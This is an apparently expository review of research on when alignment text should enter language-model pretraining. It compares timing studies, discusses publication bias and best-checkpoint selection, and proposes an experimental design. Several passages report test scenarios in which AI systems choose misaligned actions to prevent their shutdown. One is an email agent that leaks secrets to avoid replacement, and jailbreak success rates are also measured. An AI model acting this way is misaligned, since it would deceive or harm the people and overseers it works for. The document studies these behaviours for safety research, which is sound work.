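| never | 0 | 0 points |

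The two middle starts come out safest and the model without safety text comes out worst, as in the study. A hump like this is plausible because the first refusals might teach a model most of what it can learn from refusals, while every further rewritten page adds to its knowledge of dangerous topics. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the data are consistent with it.

One more run could start the safety material at 0 percent of training and thin it to 40 percent of its usual density, which would match the total dose of the 60 percent start. If that model were just as safe as the one from the 60 percent start, the dose would explain the result. Each run took 32 H100 chips six to seven days, or about 5,000 chip-hours.

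The SafeBeam results can be explained without a hump. The earliest start gives the model the most practice at predicting the tag, so it would do best under SafeBeam even if the timing of that practice made no difference.

### What the "5 seeds" vary

The error bands in the paper's charts cover sampling noise but not variation between training runs with different seeds. The captions label the bands as standard deviations over "5 seeds", but according to the appendix, the researchers averaged over five sampled answers. The SafeBeam results confirm this. They have no bands because, according to the captions, SafeBeam is deterministic, but five separately trained models would still differ from one another under SafeBeam.

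The same problem affects a result about the models' internal activations. Sam and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in models trained on safety material earlier. The captions give the spread over "5 training runs", but the appendix describes only refitting the classifier, on 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples.

With one model per start time, chance could easily produce the main pattern. If the start time made no difference, one of the two delayed starts would still come out safest of the three two-thirds of the time. The versions with and without the tag required separate runs, which adds a little evidence, but a delayed start would come out safest in both 44 percent of the time by chance. The tests after instruction tuning and after mathematics training add less evidence than they seem to, because they reuse the same pretrained models.

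### Alignment stories throughout, or only at the end

Tice and colleagues, also in January 2026, tested whether models with 6.9 billion weights come to behave the way their training text describes AI systems behaving. Each of the 4,174 test questions describes a situation in which a misaligned action would help an AI system, for instance by preventing its shutdown, and gives that action and an aligned one as options. The researchers generated about 2,800 alignment documents for each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, and none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

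The doses were very unequal:

| Where the documents appear | Alignment tokens | Share of the text at that stage | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | about 5.5 billion | 1% | the full schedule |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1% | restarts at 75% of the original peak, falls to zero |
| Continued pretraining after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 50% | restarts at 75% again, falls to zero |

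These are the percentages of misaligned choices on the article questions:

| Where the documents appear | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

In the base models, inserting alignment documents later worked better despite the smaller dose. Recency and concentration are enough to explain this, since alignment documents made up half of the last billion tokens before the test. Documents about AI systems behaving badly also had a larger effect when inserted later, raising misaligned choices to 50.8 percent when spread throughout, 67.2 percent in midtraining and 73.5 percent in continued pretraining.

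After post-training, the order changed, with insertion throughout doing best, continued pretraining close behind, and midtraining clearly worse. Midtraining alone captured most of the benefit in the base models and in the post-trained models with the longer prompt, where it achieved 81 percent of the improvement from insertion throughout. Without that prompt, it achieved only 49 percent, compared with 91 percent for continued pretraining. Tice and colleagues' conclusion that midtraining alone captures the majority of the benefit therefore doesn't hold for post-trained models without the longer prompt.

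Two comparisons in the table are cleaner than the rest. The models with documents throughout also received the midtraining documents, so comparing them with the midtraining-only models isolates the effect of 5 billion extra tokens during pretraining (apart from a reshuffling of the data). Those tokens made the base model 3 points worse but the post-trained model 11 points better. The midtraining and continued-pretraining models received the same dose, and the continued-pretraining models, which received it later and more densely, did better both before and after post-training. These results give little sign of a closing window. If the model had become less receptive by midtraining, something about the final stage must have more than made up for it.

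Dose may matter less for the base models than the elevenfold difference suggests, because misalignment rates across the midtraining checkpoints typically got close to their final level early in the stage. The first checkpoint came after 8.4 billion tokens, which included only about 84 million tokens of alignment documents. But a dose large enough to change a base model may still be too small for the change to survive post-training.

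Insertion throughout beat continued pretraining by 2 points, which is too small a lead to rely on. In a parallel series, the researchers first removed most discussion of AI from the ordinary training text. In that series, continued pretraining did best after post-training (11.9 percent, against 15.6 for insertion throughout), but insertion throughout did best with the longer prompt (7.3 against 12.4). The error bars cover eight ways of presenting the questions, not repeated training runs. Tice and colleagues cite a study by van der Wal and colleagues as evidence that training is stable across seeds, but that study also found two outliers.

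Surprisingly, when documents about AI systems behaving badly were spread throughout training, the post-trained model made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline (26.9 percent against 34.9). Adding them only in midtraining or afterwards raised the rate to about 45 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes a bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, part of the benefit of early alignment documents may come from the model's familiarity with the topic, regardless of how the AI systems in the documents behave.

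### The same comments from token zero or at the end

Minder and colleagues (August 2026) removed the difference in dose. They trained models on first-person comments that follow a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, a second only in the final stage, and a third at both times, which doubled its dose. Two baselines were trained without the comments. The researchers ran the experiment on models with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, and again on models with 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. All models then received the same fine-tuning.

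To match the training text, the researchers showed the late model the commented documents a second time but computed the loss only on the comments. The late model and the token-zero model were therefore trained with a loss on the same tokens. The main text describes reusing all commented documents, but an appendix mentions only the harmful ones, which are about half. The length of the stage fits the main text's description. At the larger scale, it ran for 72,895 steps of 960 sequences, or 70 million sequences, which is about enough for all 51.4 million commented documents plus the 20 million sequences of ordinary text from the stage it replaced.

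The matching rules out the explanation that the token-zero model simply saw more comments or different web pages. Several other differences remain:

| | Comments throughout | Comments only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Steps over which the comments appear | 254,313 | 72,895 |
| Comments per step | 1 | about 3.5 times as many |
| Average learning rate for the comments | about 95% of the peak | 50% of the peak |
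| Length of the final decay | 25,431 steps | 72,895 steps |
| Average recency | middle of the run | close to the end |

A lower learning rate reduces the late comments' effect on the final weights, but their recency increases it. The AdamW formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the net effect. With these schedules, an average late comment should contribute about 1.8 times as much to the final weights as an average comment in the token-zero model. The optimiser alone therefore favours the late model, so the schedule is a less likely explanation wherever the token-zero model does better. The formula does not account for the effects of concentrating the comments or of learning from the same documents twice.

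The two models compare as follows:

| Test | 1.7 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in dilemmas about AI | token zero better by about 4 points | token zero better by about 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | token zero better by about 7 points | token zero better by about 14 points |
| Jailbreaks | late model equal or slightly better | late model equal or slightly better |

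The dilemmas provide the best evidence for starting early, because neither the comments nor the fine-tuning targeted them. At the larger scale, the token-zero model made 18.2 points fewer risky choices than the ordinary baseline, while the late model did not improve on the baseline. The jailbreak result, which counts an attack as successful if any of five answers complies, favors starting late. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the comments strengthens the refusals that fine-tuning teaches, but they also mention the cooldown as a possible cause.

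The growth from 4 to 19 points is weak evidence of a trend with scale, because there was hardly any effect at the smaller scale. All five models there, including the baselines, made risky choices in 62.7 to 67.0 percent of cases, so the 4 points are about the whole spread between them. The larger experiment also changed the number of weights, tokens and commented documents at the same time.

The four models come from only two long pretraining runs. The late model continues from a checkpoint of the baseline, and the model with both doses continues from a checkpoint of the token-zero model. The finding that both models with early comments beat the other two is therefore a comparison between two runs. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training seeds. A gap of 19 points would be large for seed noise, but the study didn't measure that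 noise.

The gap also depends on fine-tuning. Just before fine-tuning, the token-zero model chose the risky option only 2.8 points less often than the baseline. The large difference appeared after fine-tuning on answers written in the same voice as the comments. When fine-tuning used the original answers from the source datasets instead, most of the token-zero model's advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. Minder and colleagues say fine-tuning has to connect the assistant to the character in the comments, a step they call "persona binding".

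Another result gives more direct evidence about learning ability. Before fine-tuning, the late stage lowered risky choices from 67.1 to 56.9 percent in the model that had seen comments all along, but had little effect on the model that had seen none. Both models received the same text at the same point in training and at the same learning rate, so the difference must come from what they had learned before. This looks less like a window that closes at a fixed time than like the advantage that already having a first language gives a deaf adult learning to sign. However, this is only one comparison, and after fine-tuning the two models with early comments did about equally well on the dilemmas.

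The experiment by Minder and colleagues supports spreading the comments throughout the run rather than concentrating them at the end, at least for the dilemmas. It does not test their advice to start at token zero, because no model started 20 or 50 percent of the way through the run, and such a model might have done just as well.

### The three studies side by side

| | Sam and colleagues | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
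|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and tokens | 1.7 billion; 600 billion | 6.9 billion; 550 billion | 1.7 billion; 100 billion, and 3 billion; 500 billion |
| Start times | 0, 20, 60%, never | 0%, midtraining (91%), after midtraining | 0%, final stage (90%), both |
| Dose | 100, 80, 40, 0% of the full amount | 5.5, 0.5, 0.5 billion tokens | equal, but double for "both" |
| Tail before post-training | none | none | none |
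| Learning rate | same schedule for every start | restarts for each late stage | late comments get about half the average rate |
| Training seeds per condition | one | one | one |
| Outcomes | compliance with harmful requests | misaligned choices in AI scenarios | dilemmas, constitution questions, jailbreaks |
| Best time | 20 to 60% with ordinary sampling, usually 0% with SafeBeam | latest for base models; throughout or latest after post-training | throughout for dilemmas and constitution; late or both for jailbreaks |

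In all three studies, the alignment text either continues until pretraining or midtraining ends or appears only near the end, so no model gets it early and then trains without it. The studies therefore can't show whether alignment text in the first fifth of training has a more lasting effect than the same amount in the third fifth, as an early window would require.

The studies mostly agree on harmful requests. With ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues found no advantage to starting earliest in base or instruction-tuned models, and Minder and colleagues found none for jailbreaks. The exception is Sam and colleagues' result with SafeBeam, which relies on a tag that the other studies did not use. Minder and colleagues cite Sam and colleagues for the view that earlier safety interventions produce more robust models, but that view fits the SafeBeam results better than the results with ordinary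 sampling.

The real conflict between Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues is over how an AI system should act when its own interests are at stake. Both tested this with pairs of actions. Late text produced most of the improvement in Tice and colleagues' study, if it came in continued pretraining, but none in Minder and colleagues'. This may be because the first study's training text was closer to its test. Its alignment documents describe AI systems in the same situations that the article questions ask about, while the comments in the second study respond to ordinary web pages. Even the textbook questions, for which no documents existed, cover similar risks in the same format. On the textbook questions, continued pretraining cut misaligned choices after post-training from 29.2 to 12.6 percent.

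Researchers could check this explanation without pretraining new models, because both groups have released their models and test questions. If the models with late alignment documents do no better than their baseline on the other group's dilemmas, the conflict comes mostly from the tests. If they do much better, the content of the documents or the size of the model probably matters more.

In all three studies, early starts tended to do better relative to later ones after further training. In Tice and colleagues' study, insertion throughout was the weakest of the three options in base models but narrowly the strongest after post-training. Minder and colleagues found that most of the advantage of starting early emerged during fine-tuning. In Sam and colleagues' study, the best starts moved from 20 or 60 percent to 0 or 20 percent after training on school mathematics. An earlier start also meant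 a larger dose in two of the studies but not in the third, so dose is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Text seen alongside the full variety of pretraining data may simply become connected to more situations, which would favour spreading it out without making any stage special.

The best start time varies within each study, which is also evidence against a general window for alignment. If there were such a window, the same start time should give the best results under both decoding methods, before and after post-training, and on both dilemmas and jailbreaks. Different behaviours could still have separate windows, as some linguists propose for different parts of language.

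### Do late interventions last?

The low cost of adding alignment text late matters only if the effect lasts through later training. Several other 2026 studies examine this, but they add the text at a single late stage, so they have no model that received it early for comparison.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. The researchers trained models on documents that discuss a specification of how an AI system should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations that follow it. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking secrets. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model with 32 billion weights and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning,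 but without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. These results come from four training seeds, more than any of the three timing studies used.

The documents made less difference when fine-tuning was extensive. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations to 80,000, one of the two models reached nearly the same low rate without the documents as with them, but only if the conversations included reasoning. Both rates were close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference.

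OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less encouraging experiment from March 2026 that used the documents by Tice and colleagues. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained copies on 340 million tokens about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but no safety training.

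On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the first study. In conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored alike, and both scored at least as well as the third copy. In tasks where the copies acted as agents, their average scores were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model. This fits the odd finding that early documents about bad behaviour led to fewer misaligned choices after post-training.

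Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point at which the effect breaks down. They invented a trading world in which a dispatcher chooses ships either by a charter of fair rules or by profit. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent, although the model could still describe the charter and claimed to prefer it.

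The effect of the charter documents also depended on the method of post-training. In a smaller model, they raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues also left two of the seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. In the largest model, the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 percent. The increase was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them.

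Text that a model sees late in training can thus shape what it learns from fine-tuning that agrees with the text or leaves the motive open, but a little conflicting data can override that effect. Whether early text would resist conflicting data better is unknown, because nobody has run the conflicting fine-tuning on models that differ only in when they were trained on the charter.

In the nearest existing test, a follow-up experiment, Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models became less aligned on the dilemmas and the constitution questions, but those trained with comments from token zero remained more aligned than the others. Because they were more aligned to begin with, this is weaker evidence of durability than a smaller loss would be. On direct harmful requests, attack success rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent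 across the models, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of the lost alignment in every model, regardless of when the comments were introduced.

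## Publication bias and the selective reporting of best checkpoints

The results on alignment timing all come from experiments that somebody chose to write up. Suppose timing has no effect, but ten groups compare training stages and only the two that find a clear winner publish. The literature will contain two reported windows and no contrary evidence. Selection can also happen within a single study, when researchers test many checkpoints and outcomes and report only the ones that stand out. It continues after publication if readers check unwelcome findings more closely than welcome ones.

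### What became of 104 conference abstracts

Publication bias means that results showing an effect are more likely to be published. To measure it directly, researchers need a record of studies from before anyone decided whether to publish them, such as conference abstracts. The best-known count of such abstracts covers research on whether bilinguals are better than monolinguals at ignoring distractions and switching between tasks, a question related to the critical period.

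In *Cognitive advantage in bilingualism* (2015), de Bruin, Treccani and Della Sala searched the programmes of 169 conferences held between 1999 and 2012. They found 104 abstracts on whether bilingualism brings a cognitive advantage with results clear enough to classify, then checked which had led to a journal article by February 2014.

| Result in the abstract | Abstracts | In a journal |
|---|---|---|
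| Bilinguals did better | 40 | 27 (68%) |
| Mixed, on the whole supporting an advantage | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Mixed, partly challenging an advantage | 33 | 13 (39%) |
| No difference, or bilinguals did worse | 17 | 5 (29%) |

Sample size does not explain the gap, since supporting studies averaged 31 people per group and challenging studies averaged 28. It is unclear whether authors held back their null results or journals rejected them, because few authors answered a survey about it.

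The researchers' own group had once given the same participants four tasks, found an effect of bilingualism in one, and submitted only that result for publication. When a later study with the same task failed to reproduce the effect, they didn't submit that either. Abstracts supporting the effect reported fewer tasks on average than those challenging it (1.6 versus 2.2), so other groups may have done the same. But a study with more tasks is also more likely to include a null result by chance.

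Leivada (2023), in *A Classification Bias and an Exclusion Bias Jointly Overinflated the Estimation*, raises two objections. First, the last row of the table combines 13 abstracts that found no difference with four in which bilinguals did worse. Journals had published three of the 13 and two of the four, which suggests a penalty for null results but provides little evidence either way about negative ones. Second, the count left out theses, book chapters and conference proceedings. When Leivada included these and searched again in 2023, 33 of the 40 fully supporting abstracts and 14 of the 17 in the last row had appeared somewhere, about 82 percent of each group.

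Leivada's list also gives the place of publication. Six of the nine additional publications that found no advantage were theses or proceedings, compared with two of the six additional ones that found an advantage. By 2023, journals had published 31 of the 40 studies that found an advantage (78 percent) and 8 of the 17 that did not (47 percent). So someone who searched hard enough could have found most of the null results, but someone who read only journals would still have got too favourable a picture.

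The preference for positive results may not last, because null results are easier to publish once there is a famous claim to contradict. In *Is bilingualism losing its advantage?*, Sanchez-Azanza, López-Penadés and colleagues (2017) found that papers challenging the bilingual advantage became notably more common in 2014 and 2015. Among papers from 2014, those challenging the advantage had more citations by June 2016 than those supporting it.

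### Funnel plots and p-curves

Researchers seldom have a list of unpublished studies, so they look for signs of them in the published ones. A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise studies are at the top. If all the studies measure the same effect and none are missing, the less precise ones spread evenly to both sides and the points form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies are published only when their results are significant, one of the lower corners is empty.

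This happens because small studies need large effects to reach significance. The standard error of a difference between two groups of n people, measured in standard deviations, is about √(2/n). With 30 people per group it is 0.26, so a difference has to be about 0.5 to be significant, while with 200 per group 0.2 is enough. The average effect in the published bilingualism papers was 0.30. If that is the true size, a study with 30 people per group can reach significance only by overestimating it. The funnel plot by de Bruin and colleagues was lopsided, with larger effects in the less precise studies.

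A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than publication bias. Leivada cites the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, who pointed out that researchers recruit more people when they expect a small effect, which by itself links small studies to large effects. He simulated sets of 100 studies with none missing, and many of the plots were still asymmetrical. This objection applies especially to the bilingualism studies because their outcomes range from reaction times in healthy young adults to the age at which people are diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease.

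Methods for correcting the bias can also give different results. *Meta-Analysis Reveals a Bilingual Advantage That Is Dependent on Task and Age* reports that a bilingual advantage remained after trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies until the funnel is symmetrical. The advantage disappeared under PET-PEESE, which fits a line or curve through the funnel to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find.

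A p-curve is the distribution of the significant p-values, those below 0.05. Because it leaves out null results, it doesn't require any assumption about how many are missing. If there is no effect, the p-values are spread evenly and a fifth of them fall below 0.01, compared with about three-quarters if there is an effect and the studies have 80 percent power. Researchers who try one analysis after another and stop at the first significant one tend to produce p-values just under 0.05. A concentration of p-values near zero shows that there is a real effect, but it can't identify the cause. If every timing study gave its early starters a larger dose, the dose could produce the same pattern.

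Neither method is much use for the three alignment-timing studies. Each study has one training run per condition, so no standard error includes the variation between runs, and their outcomes are too different to plot on the same horizontal axis. Their results also favour different times, so there is no single effect for publication bias to inflate. Even three comparable studies would be too few. The usual test for a lopsided funnel fits a line, which leaves one degree of freedom with three points, so the t statistic would have to exceed 12.7 to be significant. A simple p-curve test counts how many of the significant p-values are below 0.025. If there were no effect, all three would be below 0.025 one time in eight, and it takes at least five studies for a unanimous result to be significant.

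### Little direct evidence on starting age

There is little direct evidence on whether publication bias affects research on age and language learning. Qureshi (2016), in *A meta-analysis*, combined 26 samples that compared age groups and 20 that reported correlations, and found a small to medium effect of age on grammar (0.46 standard deviations in the group comparisons). We can't tell from an average like this whether studies are missing, since selective publication would only make it larger.

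Qureshi's (2021) *A Meta-analysis* used a funnel plot to look for outliers, but then selected samples by their results. Of 38 samples, it dropped two with extreme results and seven more because they showed no age effect or a negative one. The stated reason was that other research already widely acknowledged age effects among people who live where the language is spoken. The remaining 29 samples gave an average age effect of 1.13 standard deviations, which must be too high if any of the seven were sound.

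This rule could also have changed the shape of the curve. Each sample compared people who had started before a cut-off age with those who had started after it. The difference shrank as the cut-off rose to 16 and was flat for cut-offs from 17 to 24, which Qureshi took as support for a critical period. But if the difference had kept shrinking towards zero, the rule would have removed the samples with the smallest differences, flattening the curve. Only eight samples had cut-offs of 17 or later, so one or two missing samples could matter.

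Publication bias is unlikely to explain the basic finding that people who start earlier do better, because the finding also appears in census data on more than two million people. Evidence about the shape of the decline is more vulnerable, because small samples can produce almost any shape by chance and researchers on each side have a reason to publish the shapes that support their view. Selective publication could therefore have exaggerated the evidence for breaks, for straight lines, or for both.

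### The best of many checkpoints

Selecting results within a study can create an apparent window even if the researchers publish everything they consider important. Suppose timing makes no difference, and each start time's score varies by chance around the same average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The expected score of the best of n start times is

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

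Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a score falls below x. Any of the n scores could be the best, and the other n − 1 must then lie below it. The formula gives these values, in standard deviations:

| Start times compared | Best above the average | Best above the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.73 |

If attack success rates vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the safest of ten start times will on average look 3 points safer than the typical one and 6 points safer than the worst. The whole advantage should disappear in a new run from the same start time. Testing the same model on new questions would not reveal that the advantage was due to chance.

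The same arithmetic applies to choosing which checkpoint to test after the intervention. If researchers report the best of ten checkpoints for the model with alignment text but only the final checkpoint for the baseline, the comparison favours the alignment text by 1.5 standard deviations of checkpoint noise. Reporting the best checkpoint for both models is fair only if both have the same number of checkpoints. If one model has 20 and the other has four, the first has an advantage of 0.8 standard deviations.

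These figures apply only if the scores are independent. Checkpoints from one run share much of their random variation, and so do runs that branch from the same checkpoint. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the advantage of the best score shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten beats the average by 1.1 standard deviations instead of 1.5.

Measuring more outcomes gives researchers more results to choose from. Three safety tests, each with two ways of generating answers, produce six rankings of the start times. With four start times and independent rankings, some start time would come first in at least half of the rankings 65 percent of the time, even if timing had no effect. A paper could then truthfully report that one stage was best on at least half of its tests. If researchers reported only the best of the 24 scores, it would beat the average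 by almost 2 standard deviations.

The published alignment studies report that different stages came out best on different tests, so at least some awkward results do appear. We still don't know how many other tests or start times the researchers tried, or how many groups found no clear winner and didn't publish. Full pretraining runs are expensive, which probably limits how many large experiments go unreported. Small pilot runs are much cheaper to discard, and their results can influence which stages and tests researchers choose for the large runs.

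### Who checks which results

Vanhove suspects that confirmation bias kept the wrong statistics in use in critical-period research. He argues that researchers hardly question findings that fit their hypothesis but look for all kinds of faults in findings that don't. His main example is DeKeyser and colleagues' use of correlations. He does not accuse them of bad faith, and he credits them with predictions and graphs clear enough for someone else to check. His own unnoticed error, which favoured his side, is an equally good example of this bias.

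A 1977 experiment described by de Bruin and colleagues gives firmer evidence of this habit. Michael Mahoney asked journal reviewers to judge papers with identical methods but different results. Reviewers rated the methods as better when the results were positive, and usually recommended acceptance after moderate revisions. They usually asked for major revisions or rejection when the results were negative, and mostly rejected papers with mixed results.

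Vanhove also wrote that, to his knowledge, no supporter of the critical period had ever used a suitable method such as piecewise regression. Gisela Granena and Michael Long published such an analysis the same year, using data from 65 Chinese speakers in Spain and placing breaks at ages 6 and 15. Models with these breaks explained 4 to 5 percentage points more of the variance than straight lines did. Birdsong and Vanhove count this among the few studies with evidence of a break, though with a reservation. They reject a further analysis that treated pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar scores as repeated measurements of the same thing.

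Confirmation bias can explain why a mistake lasted, but a reanalysis is needed to show that there was a mistake. The accusation of bias also applies equally to both sides, so it gives no reason to prefer a straight line to a break.

### Can anything refute the critical period?

Some critics go further and say that no result could count against the hypothesis. Singleton and Leśniewska (2024), like Vanhove, complain in *The Role of Age in Second Language Development* about the shifting age limits. Their examples run from before 4 for telling some speech sounds apart to almost 18 for grammar. Separate critical periods for different parts of language would not explain all of this variation, because the proposed ages also vary widely within a single part.

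Their other complaint is about the claim that late starters never reach native level, which a single counterexample would refute. Kinsella and Singleton (2014) tested 20 English speakers who had begun serious contact with French at an average age of 28.6, and three scored within the native range on every test. Committed supporters reply that only "scrutinized native-likeness", in every feature of the language, would count. But a bilingual's two languages always influence each other, so a long enough search will find some difference, which makes the hypothesis as impossible to disprove as "the existence of fairies".

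The supporters reasonably answer that passing a few tests is different from mastering a whole language, and that the comparison with early starters shows the standard can be met. An anonymous reviewer whom Birdsong and Vanhove quote said that some young starters are indistinguishable from native speakers, while older starters never are. When Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam gave a demanding set of tests to people who could pass for native speakers of Swedish, a handful of early starters and no late starters passed them all.

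That pattern is evidence that early starters do better, but a smooth decline would also produce it. Suppose the chance of passing each of ten independent tests is 95 percent for native speakers, 80 percent for early starters and 60 percent for late starters. The chances of passing all ten are then about 60, 11 and 0.6 percent. Almost no late starters pass all ten, even though the difference on each test is gradual, and about four in ten native speakers fail as well.

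The claim about native-likeness is therefore unfalsifiable if its supporters can keep adding tests. DeKeyser's prediction that the decline flattens after a certain age is much less open to this objection, and Vanhove praises it as "crystal-clear" and tested it himself. But DeKeyser and Long allow a milder decline after the period ends, from causes such as ageing memory, which makes even this prediction somewhat harder to refute. A claim about a window in model training needs the same precision, because no experiment can refute it if its supporters can change the stage or the behaviour after every failed test.

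### Remedies and their costs

A registered plan limits the choice of analyses. Before training begins, researchers publish which start times, tests and answer-generation methods they will use, which checkpoint they will evaluate, and what result would count against a window. In a registered report, a format the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, reviewers also judge the plan before there are any results, so they can't rate the methods by the outcome, as Mahoney's reviewers did.

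Writing a plan takes little work, but carrying out a good one is expensive. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 chip-hours for one run. At that rate, five start times with three seeds each would take 300,000 chip-hours, or about $600,000 at $2 an hour. Researchers can't foresee every failed run or unexpected result, but they can still follow these up if they say which analyses they added later. Small pilot studies shouldn't be required to have a plan, because their purpose is to find out what is worth testing.

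Conferences and journals could also set aside space for refutations. This would help with results that contradict a well-known paper, but less with a group that compares several stages, finds no difference, and has no earlier claim of a window to refute. Such a group needs a place that accepts null results, and *Language and cognitive function in children* argues that preprint servers and open data repositories already make these results easier to share.

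Releasing every checkpoint would let others see whether the reported one was typical. A model with 6.9 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so 100 checkpoints need 1.4 terabytes, which is cheap to store compared with training. Companies may refuse for commercial or safety reasons, but they could still publish every checkpoint's scores on every test. Even with all checkpoints released, others wouldn't see runs that a group kept to itself, and later researchers would have more results to pick from.

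None of this ensures that people check welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones. Vanhove suggests that supporters and sceptics of the critical period should agree on the protocol for one large study and run it together. Groups that favour early alignment text and groups that favour late alignment text could do the same. They would then have to agree on which tests count before seeing the results.

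## What a study must show before a best checkpoint counts as a window

The field has no agreed standard for what counts as a window. The one proposed here is based on the mistakes and the good practice in the studies above. It separates four claims, because evidence for a weak claim is often mistaken for evidence of a stronger one.

### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
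|---|---|---|
| Timing matters at equal dose | the same dose at two or more start points, at the same learning rate, with the tail varied separately and several seeds | all the differences are too small to matter, or they depend only on the tail |
| The effect of timing is not smooth | at least five start points for one edge or seven for two; a model with breaks predicts new runs better than smooth curves do | a smooth curve predicts new runs at least as well |
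| The window has edges at known points | a confidence interval for each edge, and the same edges in longer runs | the intervals cover most of training, or the edges move with the length of the tail |
| A known cause moves the edges | researchers change the cause alone, and the edges move as predicted | the cause changes and the edges stay put |

The first claim can hold for a smooth trend as easily as for a window. A non-significant difference isn't enough to refute it, because small studies often miss real differences, as Vanhove showed for age groups. Researchers should state in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, and reject the claim only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

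The second claim excludes a gradual peak, which is easy to confuse with a window. For example, the benefit of an intervention might rise gradually until 40 percent of training and then fall gradually. The peak would be a real best time to intervene, and a developer could use it, but no sharp change in benefit would mark the start or end of a window.

For the fourth claim, suppose researchers think a window opens once a model predicts ordinary text well enough. Better text early in training should then open the window after fewer tokens, but at the same loss. If the window still opens after the same number of tokens, the explanation is wrong, although the window may be real. Something similar happened to the idea that early training on brackets helps models by teaching them grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the benefit persisted in models with up to 7 billion weights but didn't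 consistently accompany better grammar scores. The benefit appeared only with artificial tasks that improved the models' ability to retrieve earlier text.

### A design that could test the first three claims

Take a model with 1.7 billion weights and a planned run of 100 billion tokens, the smaller of the two scales that Minder and colleagues used. The intervention is a block of 10 billion tokens, a tenth of which are alignment text. The experiment has four steps:

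1. Train a control model on ordinary text for 120 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and save a checkpoint every 10 billion.
2. Branch from the starting weights and from the checkpoints at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 billion tokens. Train each of the ten branches on the block, then on ordinary text until it also reaches 120 billion.
3. Copy every branch and the control at 100 and at 120 billion tokens. Train each copy on another 10 billion tokens of ordinary text while the learning rate falls to zero, then test it.
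4. Repeat everything with four more training seeds.

Every block then has the same dose and learning rate, apart from a brief warm-up at the start. The method depends on a constant rate followed by a short cooldown being a realistic way to train. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) provides good evidence that it is. A model with 1 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.2 across standard tests with this schedule and 46.3 with the usual cosine schedule. The cooldown took up a fifth of that run, but in a smaller model a tenth was about enough to match the cosine schedule.

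A cosine schedule would not allow this kind of branching, because a checkpoint from a run with a decaying learning rate is not equivalent to the midpoint of a longer run (*Survey of Optimizers*, 2026). *Survey of Optimizers* adds that the best constant learning rate may depend on the planned training length, so the rate used here may suit one of the two lengths slightly better.

The two run lengths help distinguish a window from forgetting. Suppose the block's effect survives 60 billion tokens of later training, including the cooldown, but no longer. In the shorter run, only blocks that start at 40 billion tokens or later will work, which looks like a window opening at 40 billion. In the longer run, the apparent opening moves to 60 billion. If the opening reflected the model's stage of development instead, it would stay at 40 billion in both runs.

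Before training, researchers should choose a continuous score as the outcome, such as the log-odds that the model gives to the safer of two answers, averaged over a fixed set of questions. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) briefly tripled the weight decay at various checkpoints of a small network learning arithmetic, then compared each branch with an undisturbed one. Accuracy would have missed most effects because it was below 1 percent at 61 percent of the checkpoints and above 99 percent at another 14 percent, so Truong used the logarithm of the loss instead. The study also developed its method on five seeds and confirmed its first result on ten new ones, a split that would suit timing studies too.

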